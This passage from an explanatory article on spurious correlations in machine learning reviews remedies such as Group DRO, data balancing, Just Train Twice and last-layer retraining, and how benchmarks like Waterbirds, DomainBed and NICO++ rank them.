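| Standard settings, until the network fits the data | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | – |
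| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

They conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement under standard settings. This holds for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds it gained 17 points.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It prevented the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determined which errors the network made. On Waterbirds, ordinary training did poorly on the minority, classifying only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Early stopping works in a similar way, because training ends before the network can memorise the exceptions. With early stopping, Group DRO's average test accuracy was about 1 to 3 points below that of ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help and only early stopping worked.

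Even with the strong penalty, the model overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives the small group more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

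### What robust training can achieve by reweighting

Group DRO changes the weights of groups during training, which raises the question of whether it can find anything that ordinary training with suitable fixed weights could not. Arjovsky and colleagues address this in Proposition 2 of their paper on invariant risk minimisation. They consider robust training over environments, with an optional baseline $r_e$ for environments that are noisier than others:

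$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \; \left( R^e(f) - r_e \right)$$

Under regularity conditions, there are weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for which the solution is a stationary point of the weighted risk $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$. At a stationary point the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0$$

No small change to the robust solution can reduce all the highest risks at once, because that change would give a better solution. Some weighted average of the gradients of those risks must therefore be zero. Environments whose risk is below the maximum get a weight of zero.

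In the regression example with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, every weighting of the two environments gives the spurious feature $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. The robust solution without baselines is the best rule for the noisier environment, so it gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.95, slightly more than the 0.94 from ordinary training. If the link between the label and $X_2$ reverses in that environment, the robust solution's squared error is about 150, compared with 20 for the causal rule. No choice of baselines would help, because baselines only change which weighting the solution corresponds to.

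Robust training therefore gives no guarantee for shifts outside the mixtures of the training data. It can still help against spurious features, because the mixtures depend on how developers divide the data. If they use the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of cases in every mixture, so the test environment, with 10%, lies outside. If they instead divide the same images into four groups by label and colour, the mixtures cover every level of agreement from 0% to 100% and include the test environment. In an equal mixture of the four groups, colour carries no information about the label, so ordinary training on that mixture does not favour models that use it.

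Nor does the proposition show that fixed weights can replace robust training. A stationary point need not be a minimum. Suppose there are only three candidate models, with these losses on two groups:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Robust training selects C. For any fixed weights, however, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting never selects C. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case with a non-convex loss. They prove that suitable weights exist for convex losses, but finding them requires solving the robust problem first.

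A common heuristic is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency. "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" compares this with Group DRO on worst-group accuracy. Reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below Group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, which was lower than both ordinary training and Group DRO's 77.7%.

### Balancing the groups

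In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how much of Group DRO's benefit comes from balancing the groups alone. They either sampled small groups more often or discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest. They tuned every method with 50 random combinations of settings and averaged worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

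Group DRO averaged 80.5% across the four datasets, compared with 78.8% for discarding examples and 78.4% for sampling small groups more often. Its lead came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the balancing methods scored less than 70%. On the other three datasets, discarding examples averaged 82.2%, slightly better than group DRO's 81.3%.

Negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, appear in only about 7% of its training examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Equalising the six groups to remove this cue leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples, so the network loses a lot of information about language. Group DRO can keep all the data and shift the weights only as far as the losses require.

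One advantage of discarding data is that, unlike the other methods, it does not depend on strong regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, discarding data lost 1.5 points, while oversampling small groups lost 12 and Group DRO about 10. As explained earlier, linear models that can separate their training data behave the same way. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a max-margin classifier, cutting all groups to the same size improves worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, which distorts the boundary much as geometric skew does.

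Balancing classes instead of groups needs no group labels and can still help. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, but 2.9% once the two hair-colour classes are equally common. Sampling the smaller class more often averaged 76.2%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Discarding examples from the larger class averaged only 69.6%, possibly because it can remove most of a rare group.

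### Upweighting a first model's errors

If no one has labelled the groups, a first model's mistakes can serve as a substitute for group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times. The first network's training must stop early, because a network that fits all the training data makes no mistakes to collect.

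The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but its average accuracy was about 4 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

The method works by roughly balancing the groups. The first model misclassified 87.5% of waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training set but 19% of the model's errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified example with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular examples. Their figures also imply that about half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. The researchers suspect that the first model misclassified these birds because waterbirds are rare in the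 training set. Removing them from the repeated examples lowered accuracy by 6 points, so they were still useful.

CVaR also concentrates on examples with high losses, but it reselects them at every step. Its accuracy on Waterbirds was only 75.9%, and the worst group's share of the selected examples varied between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they updated their list of errors during the second training run. Accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs but 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

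Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage over ordinary training when Idrissi and colleagues tuned both with the same care. It averaged 74.1%, less than a percentage point above ordinary training and about two points below class balancing.

### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far are meant to change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary, because a network trained in the usual way already contains the core features and its last layer just gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

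They tested networks on Waterbirds images in which they had replaced the background with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training data | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

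Even the network whose training data contained no exceptions recognised birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. However, all these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned to recognise birds before being trained on this dataset.

A second experiment used networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart, such as coats and dresses or cars and trucks. When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, the networks scored 0% on images with the pairing reversed. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' internal features, using balanced data. It identified the bottom class with high accuracy for digits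 and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When 1% of the networks' training images had the reversed pairing, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all the tasks.

Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), turns this test into a remedy. Developers train a network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. This set can include hard exceptions like the cow on sand from the earlier max-margin example. The examples should be new, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data works considerably less well. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) therefore divides the training set in advance, using one part to learn the features and the other to fit the last layer.

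Refitting one layer takes minutes, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for worst-group accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report similar results for DFR and Group DRO on Waterbirds, at 92.3% and 91.6%. In their results on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts, DFR reaches 87.3% and Group DRO 76.1%, although DFR uses no group labels for the main training set.

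Researchers had also reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data have the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that retraining raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the new data had better group balance than the training set, but brought no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. They had first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on their average, which is determined by the majority. This did not seem to happen within the usual training time on any of four datasets.

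Some versions of the method balance the groups without group labels. *Automatic feature reweighting*, for example, balances the classes and then gives each new example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat{p} = 0.1$ gets 30 times the weight of one with $\hat{p} = 0.95$. Like Just Train Twice, this shifts weight to the groups on which the network does badly. Hill and colleagues conclude that such indirect balancing accounts for most of the gain.

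None of this helps if the network has not learned the core feature, as happened with the cars and trucks.

### How many group labels are needed

Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Among the methods that Idrissi and colleagues compared, the best one without group labels in training was about 4 points behind the best one with them. But they chose every method's settings using a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, the same change lowered Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% they report for ordinary training with group labels for validation.

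A small number of labels can be enough. Liu and colleagues reduced the validation set for Waterbirds to 119 examples without losing accuracy, but accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 examples were enough.

These numbers depend on which examples the validation set contains. Hill and colleagues note that the held-out data for Waterbirds have a different distribution from the training data. A random sample of 119 images from the training set would include only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to compare models. Developers who can only sample from their biased data would need to label many more images to find enough examples that break the correlation.

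*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested Group DRO and DFR with little data and the same strong correlation in training and validation. It also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions a network relied on. The clustering had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set to break the correlation. Bender, one of the study's two authors, had introduced that method earlier, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

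Yadav and colleagues also create missing examples, using an image generator to place each object in front of new backgrounds. They first train a network to produce similar features for the same object on different backgrounds, then apply Group DRO. Their method scores 92.5% on Waterbirds, within the margin of error of DFR's 92.3%. On MetaShift, another image dataset with varying contexts, it scores 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR.

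Both the labels and the generated images require someone to know what the spurious feature is. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can tolerate imperfectly specified groups, but *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021) found that the group labels in standard datasets do not capture all the spurious correlations in them. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), researchers still evaluate many methods as if all the relevant groups were known. If developers balance their data by background but a watermark also accompanies one class, the retrained last layer can still rely on the watermark.

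## Which benchmarks test the remedies, and how do the methods score?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from *group-shift tests*, in which every group in the test data also occurs in training and only the proportions of the groups change. A *new-environment test* measures accuracy in an environment that contributed no training data, such as another hospital. Researchers designed reweighting methods mainly for group shifts and invariance methods mainly for new environments, so a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

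### The same groups in new proportions

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group shift. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, but in the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Researchers adapted the other three standard datasets from existing collections. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, and the usual test takes hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", which the model can use as a shortcut. In CivilComments, the spurious features are mentions of demographic identities.

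Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, list the sizes of the training sets and their groups:

| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | 16 | 148,304 | 31,282 (21.1%) | 1,003 (0.7%) |

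The smallest groups are waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, and sentence pairs in MultiNLI that contain a negation word and whose second sentence follows from the first. The usual measure for all four datasets is worst-group accuracy. A high score shows that a method made good use of the few training examples that break the spurious correlation, but it doesn't measure how the model would handle a background that never appeared in training.

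### Environments that training never saw

The most widely used new-environment test for images is DomainBed, a software package and collection of datasets by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It includes seven datasets, each divided into environments:

- Colored MNIST has three environments, which differ in how often colour agrees with the label.
- Rotated MNIST has six, with the digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees.
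- PACS shows the same kinds of objects in paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches.
- VLCS combines four older collections of photographs.
- Office-Home has artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of everyday objects.
- Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations.
- DomainNet has six styles of image, from photographs to quick drawings.

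DomainBed holds out one environment, trains on the others and measures average accuracy in the held-out one. It repeats this for every environment and averages the results. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct for an image.

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses shifts that occur in practice, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital or identifying animals at a new camera location. It also includes group shifts, as in the CivilComments dataset, and the performance measure depends on the task. Yang and colleagues point out that the original WILDS comparison covered only four methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists that comparison among several independent ones with mixed results, some of which found that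 ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods or better.

### No clear winner on DomainBed

Before DomainBed, researchers tested their methods with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning, so a higher score might reflect a larger network rather than a better method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested every method under the same conditions. For all but the two MNIST datasets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

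"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested each method on each hidden environment with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. It repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. In total, it trained 58,000 models across 14 methods, including IRM, Group DRO and several methods that match feature distributions.

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant at the 5% level. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, had the highest average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either CORAL or ordinary training.

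An earlier version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), compared nine methods. With validation data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. IRM and Group DRO fell further behind on DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training.

In DomainBed, Group DRO treats each training environment as a group, so the held-out environment is usually not a mixture of the training groups. On Waterbirds, the training groups include every combination of bird type and background that appears in the test set.

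Ordinary training also compared well with previously published results. It averaged 81.9% across four datasets, while the best published competitor on each dataset averaged 81.6%. On PACS, however, one competitor scored 87.8% and ordinary training scored 85.5%. Ordinary training did well partly because it used a larger network than some of the earlier work, which used an 18-layer ResNet.

These results do not show that the methods are equally good, because three repetitions are too few to detect small differences reliably. Many of the methods also become ordinary training when their penalty weight is zero, so a search over settings can find a version that does about as well. The shifts may also be too mild to penalise reliance on spurious features, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue of most leading datasets.

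The exact scores may also be hard to reproduce. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) found that the released DomainBed code, run with the supplied random seeds, tried different settings from those used for the published results.

### How the choice of settings changes the ranking

Every method has settings that developers must choose before they have labelled data from the new environment. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing them:

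- *Training-environment validation* sets aside 20% of each training environment and selects the model with the highest accuracy on these examples. It assumes that the new environment will resemble the old ones.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* trains without one of the training environments and tests on it, then does the same for each of the others. It assumes that the old and new environments are draws from the same population of environments.
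- *Test-environment validation* selects the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the hidden environment. Developers could not do this in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it only to see what better selection might achieve.

Colored MNIST shows why the choice of validation data matters. Suppose a developer trains one network using IRMv1 with a penalty weight of zero, which amounts to ordinary training, and another with a large penalty weight. Going by the original experiment, the ordinary network would be almost 17 points more accurate on validation images from the training environments, while the penalised network would be about 50 points more accurate on validation images from the test environment.

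Validation data that resemble the test data help ordinary training much less than they help IRM, because few settings of ordinary training produce a network that ignores colour. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 results for Colored MNIST, averaged over all three hidden environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when settings were chosen using validation data from the training environments. When settings were chosen using validation data from the hidden environment, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. Only the selection rule differed between the two comparisons, and IRM had an advantage only when that rule used data from the hidden environment.

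Colored MNIST also changed the overall ranking. IRM's average over all seven datasets was one point below that of ordinary training with training-environment validation, but 0.3 points above it with test-environment validation (69.2% to 68.9%). On the other six datasets, IRM still averaged about 1.8 points less than ordinary training.

Leaving out one environment at a time for validation does not solve the problem on Colored MNIST, where both methods scored below 37%. The dataset has three environments, and DomainBed hides one for testing. Holding out another for validation leaves IRM with only one environment to train on and nothing to compare it with.

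Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly disclose any use of test data for selection. Even for ordinary training, test-environment validation raised the average by 2.3 points in the 2021 version, so better selection rules might help every method. Scores on group-shift tests need the same caution, because a method that "needs no group labels" may still depend on group labels in the validation set, as Just Train Twice did.

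### Several shifts in one dataset

A low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues separate these causes by treating an input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and other attributes $a$, such as the background. The probability of a label is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

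The middle fraction measures what the attribute adds. For a picture in which the bird is too blurred to identify, if both kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird 95% of the time, the fraction is $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$ for the matching label and 0.1 for the other. Multiplying by $P(y) = 0.5$ gives probabilities of 95% and 5%. If the bird is clear enough to identify, the fraction is 1 and the best predictor ignores the background. The formula describes how much use of the background the data justify, and a trained network may use it more.

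Yang and colleagues derive four kinds of shift from this formula. In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute accompanies a label in training but not in testing. In *attribute imbalance*, some attributes are rare in training, and in *class imbalance*, some labels are rare. In *attribute generalisation*, the test data contain attributes absent from the training data, as in a new-environment test.

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" finds a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance in Waterbirds, and a spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA. It lists no spurious correlation for MultiNLI, which it classifies as attribute imbalance, or for CivilComments, which it classifies as both attribute and class imbalance. A method that improves worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI or CivilComments may therefore be compensating for rare examples rather than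 removing a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that existing methods improve worst-group accuracy under some kinds of shift but not others. This is consistent with the large gains on Waterbirds and the negligible ones on DomainBed.

They also found that when group labels aren't available for model selection, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* is a useful substitute. CelebA suggests why this can work. A network that misclassifies every blond man loses less than one point of average accuracy but almost 6 points on the blond class, because blond men make up almost 6% of blond people. Developers always have class labels, so this rule requires no extra labeling.

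Worst-group accuracy can conflict with other goals, particularly *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct. In an invented set of 5,000 men, 100 are blond. One classifier correctly labels 50 of the blond men and wrongly labels 100 other men as blond. A second correctly labels 85 but wrongly labels 500. The second has higher worst-group accuracy (85% versus 50%) but lower precision (15% versus 33%). In a medical test, the additional false alarms could outweigh the benefit of detecting more cases.

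### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

Benchmarks for spurious correlations can rank the same methods differently, though they should rank them similarly if they all measure how well methods cope with such correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) showed this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using scores published by Yang and colleagues. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Published WILDS results showed similar disagreements.

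Some of the disagreement could be noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 possible groups, but only 17,483 test images, or about 49 per group. With so few images, each group's accuracy is uncertain, and the lowest of them depends partly on chance. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, the best method on NICO++ scored 37.78%, resampling 35.56% and Group DRO 33.33%. These scores equal 17/45, 16/45 and 15/45, so they could be averages over three runs on a group of 15 images. If so, each method beat the next by one correct prediction out of 45.

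Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way must do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. The benchmark must also give different methods different scores. It should agree most with other benchmarks in which spurious correlations cause a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one network in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

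$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{inputs, ordinary network})}$$

A large $K$ means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps the worst group a lot. If $K$ is near zero, the group is difficult for some other reason. Strengthening the correlation between background and bird in Waterbirds raised $K$, and adding noise to the background lowered it. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same $K$ as the original, 1.32.

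CelebA had the highest value, 2.39, while MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor pictures of cats and dogs, had 0.18 and NICO++ had −0.47. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore seem to measure different things. A method can do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong, and averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet pictures, met none of the three requirements. The standard deviation of an ordinary network's accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI failed the third requirement because its agreement with other benchmarks did not depend on how similar their values of $K$ were. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing how researchers use MultiNLI, which was designed for another purpose.

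The result for MultiNLI is less certain than the one for ImageNetBG. Only one other dataset in the comparison, CivilComments, consists of text, so the test compared MultiNLI's $K$ with values from image networks. Bell and colleagues themselves say that $K$ depends on the type of network and that values from different types cannot be compared. But MultiNLI's low $K$, −0.15, is consistent with Yang and colleagues' decision not to classify it as a spurious correlation.

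Bell and colleagues suggest that developers with a new dataset compute its $K$ and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The suggested method did at least as well as the two alternatives, Group DRO and resampling, on five of the eight. But its average score was 71.8%, slightly less than the 72.3% from always resampling small groups more often, and on MetaShift it was almost 8 points worse than resampling. The evidence supports choosing benchmarks carefully more than it supports this rule.

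The methods with consistently high scores in their comparison were resampling, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT, which retrains only the classifier on top of the features. Always using Group DRO would have averaged 71.5% on the same eight datasets, less than a percentage point below resampling. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' earlier finding that simple balancing achieves most of what Group DRO does.

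### Scores from 2026

Scores from different papers do not belong in one ranking. Group DRO scores 84.8% on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' runs and 91.6% in Yadav and colleagues'. On NICO++, it scores 33.3% in one paper and 76.1% in the other, a gap too large to reflect the method itself. Tuning, the number of training runs and the choice of images can easily affect scores more than the choice of method does.

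Comparisons within one paper are more informative. Yadav and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for every method. Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points on Waterbirds, 5.8 on MetaShift and 1.2 on NICO++. Bell and colleagues' values of $K$ rank the datasets in the same order, which suggests that Group DRO helps most where a spurious correlation causes most of the difficulty. But this evidence covers only three datasets, and the gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Waterbirds.

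The reproducibility study, which Delzer and Bender published in April 2026, examined a harder situation, in which developers have few images and almost no exceptions to the spurious correlation. It used five image datasets:

- *Squares* consists of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
- *CelebA Smiling* asks whether a person is smiling, and the researchers added a watermark whose opacity is correlated with the answer.
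- *CelebA Blond* is the usual hair-colour task.
- *Camelyon17* asks whether tissue contains breast cancer, and images from the two hospitals differ in colour. Using it this way turns a new-environment dataset from WILDS into a group-shift test.
- *Follicles* asks whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, and the follicle's size is the spurious feature.

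Delzer and Bender cut every dataset except Follicles to 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of each, the spurious feature agreed with the class in 98% of the images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one group was this small. Follicles kept its natural imbalance and its 1,507 images.

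For each of these nine tests, they trained one 18-layer ResNet from random weights and applied five corrections to it. These included Group DRO, DFR and two methods from the ClArC family, which first estimate the direction in the network's feature space that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

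The fifth method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes each picture slightly until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. For instance, if the generator has only darkened the background, the network gets another training picture that breaks the correlation between background and class.

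The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies in the test data, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels received the true ones. It shows the symmetric versions and Follicles, and the last column averages all nine tests:

| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
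| DFR | 52.1 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine tests. It failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where mean accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR did best there, with a mean accuracy of 81.8%. Averaged over all nine tests, worst-group accuracy was 22% without correction, 48% with Group DRO and 63% with CFKD.

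CFKD needed no group labels, but the comparison favours it in one respect. The researchers used a teacher network trained on balanced data without the spurious correlation, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert.

DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on training images instead of new ones, to give every method the same data. For most datasets, this meant 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, leaving little error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second to CFKD.

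The validation sets contained so few exceptions that choosing among models was unreliable for every method. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the uncorrected network had a mean group accuracy of 75.0% in validation but 55.3% in testing. Its validation scores are consistent with misclassifying both images in one minority group and correctly classifying the other 198 images, including both in the other minority group.

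The study used one network per dataset, so it cannot show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated. Its results also do not apply directly to pretrained networks, which may have learned the core features from other data.

### Missing labels and familiar pictures

Worst-group accuracy covers only labelled groups. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps of the regions a network used, and came across other spurious features. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour rather than gender. In Camelyon17, they followed a black bar that covers part of some images and, in this small sample, occurred in only one class.

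Inferred labels were also too inaccurate to replace human ones. The clustering produced usable labels for only five of the nine tests. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. On Follicles, replacing the true labels with inferred ones lowered DFR's mean group accuracy from 82.7% to 76.1% and Group DRO's from 79.2% to 73.5%. RR-ClArC's fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

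Delzer and Bender note that some of the human labels in CelebA are inconsistent or wrong. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender label, which annotators chose for the people pictured, reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

Pretraining raises a different problem, because a network may already have trained on the test images or similar ones. The images in ImageNetBG come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on some of them. In a new-environment test, pretraining may have included images similar to those in the hidden environment. When DomainBed hides the photographs in PACS, the network trains on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but starts from weights learned on ImageNet's photographs. In the 2021 results, ordinary training reached 97.2% accuracy on the hidden photographs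 and between 79.3% and 84.7% on the other three styles. This gap does not measure the effect of pretraining, because photographs may simply be easier to classify. Measuring that effect would require comparing networks pretrained with and without photographs.

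## Do causal predictors beat ordinary ones on real shifts?

When an invariance method scores badly on a benchmark, it may have failed to find the stable features. A more direct test is to train ordinary models on only the causes of the label and see whether they predict better in new environments than models that use every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using tabular data about people. Each column in such data has a meaning, and published research often indicates whether it affects the outcome.

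### Sixteen tasks with known features

Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and held part of each dataset out of training to serve as a new environment. For predicting income, they split the data by US region and held out New England. For unemployment, they split it by education level and held out people without a high-school diploma.

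The researchers sorted the features with the help of published studies and a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider set of *arguably causal* features also includes those that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and those whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

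For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can increase their weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, because diabetes makes them more likely. The strict definition leaves few features:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
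|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
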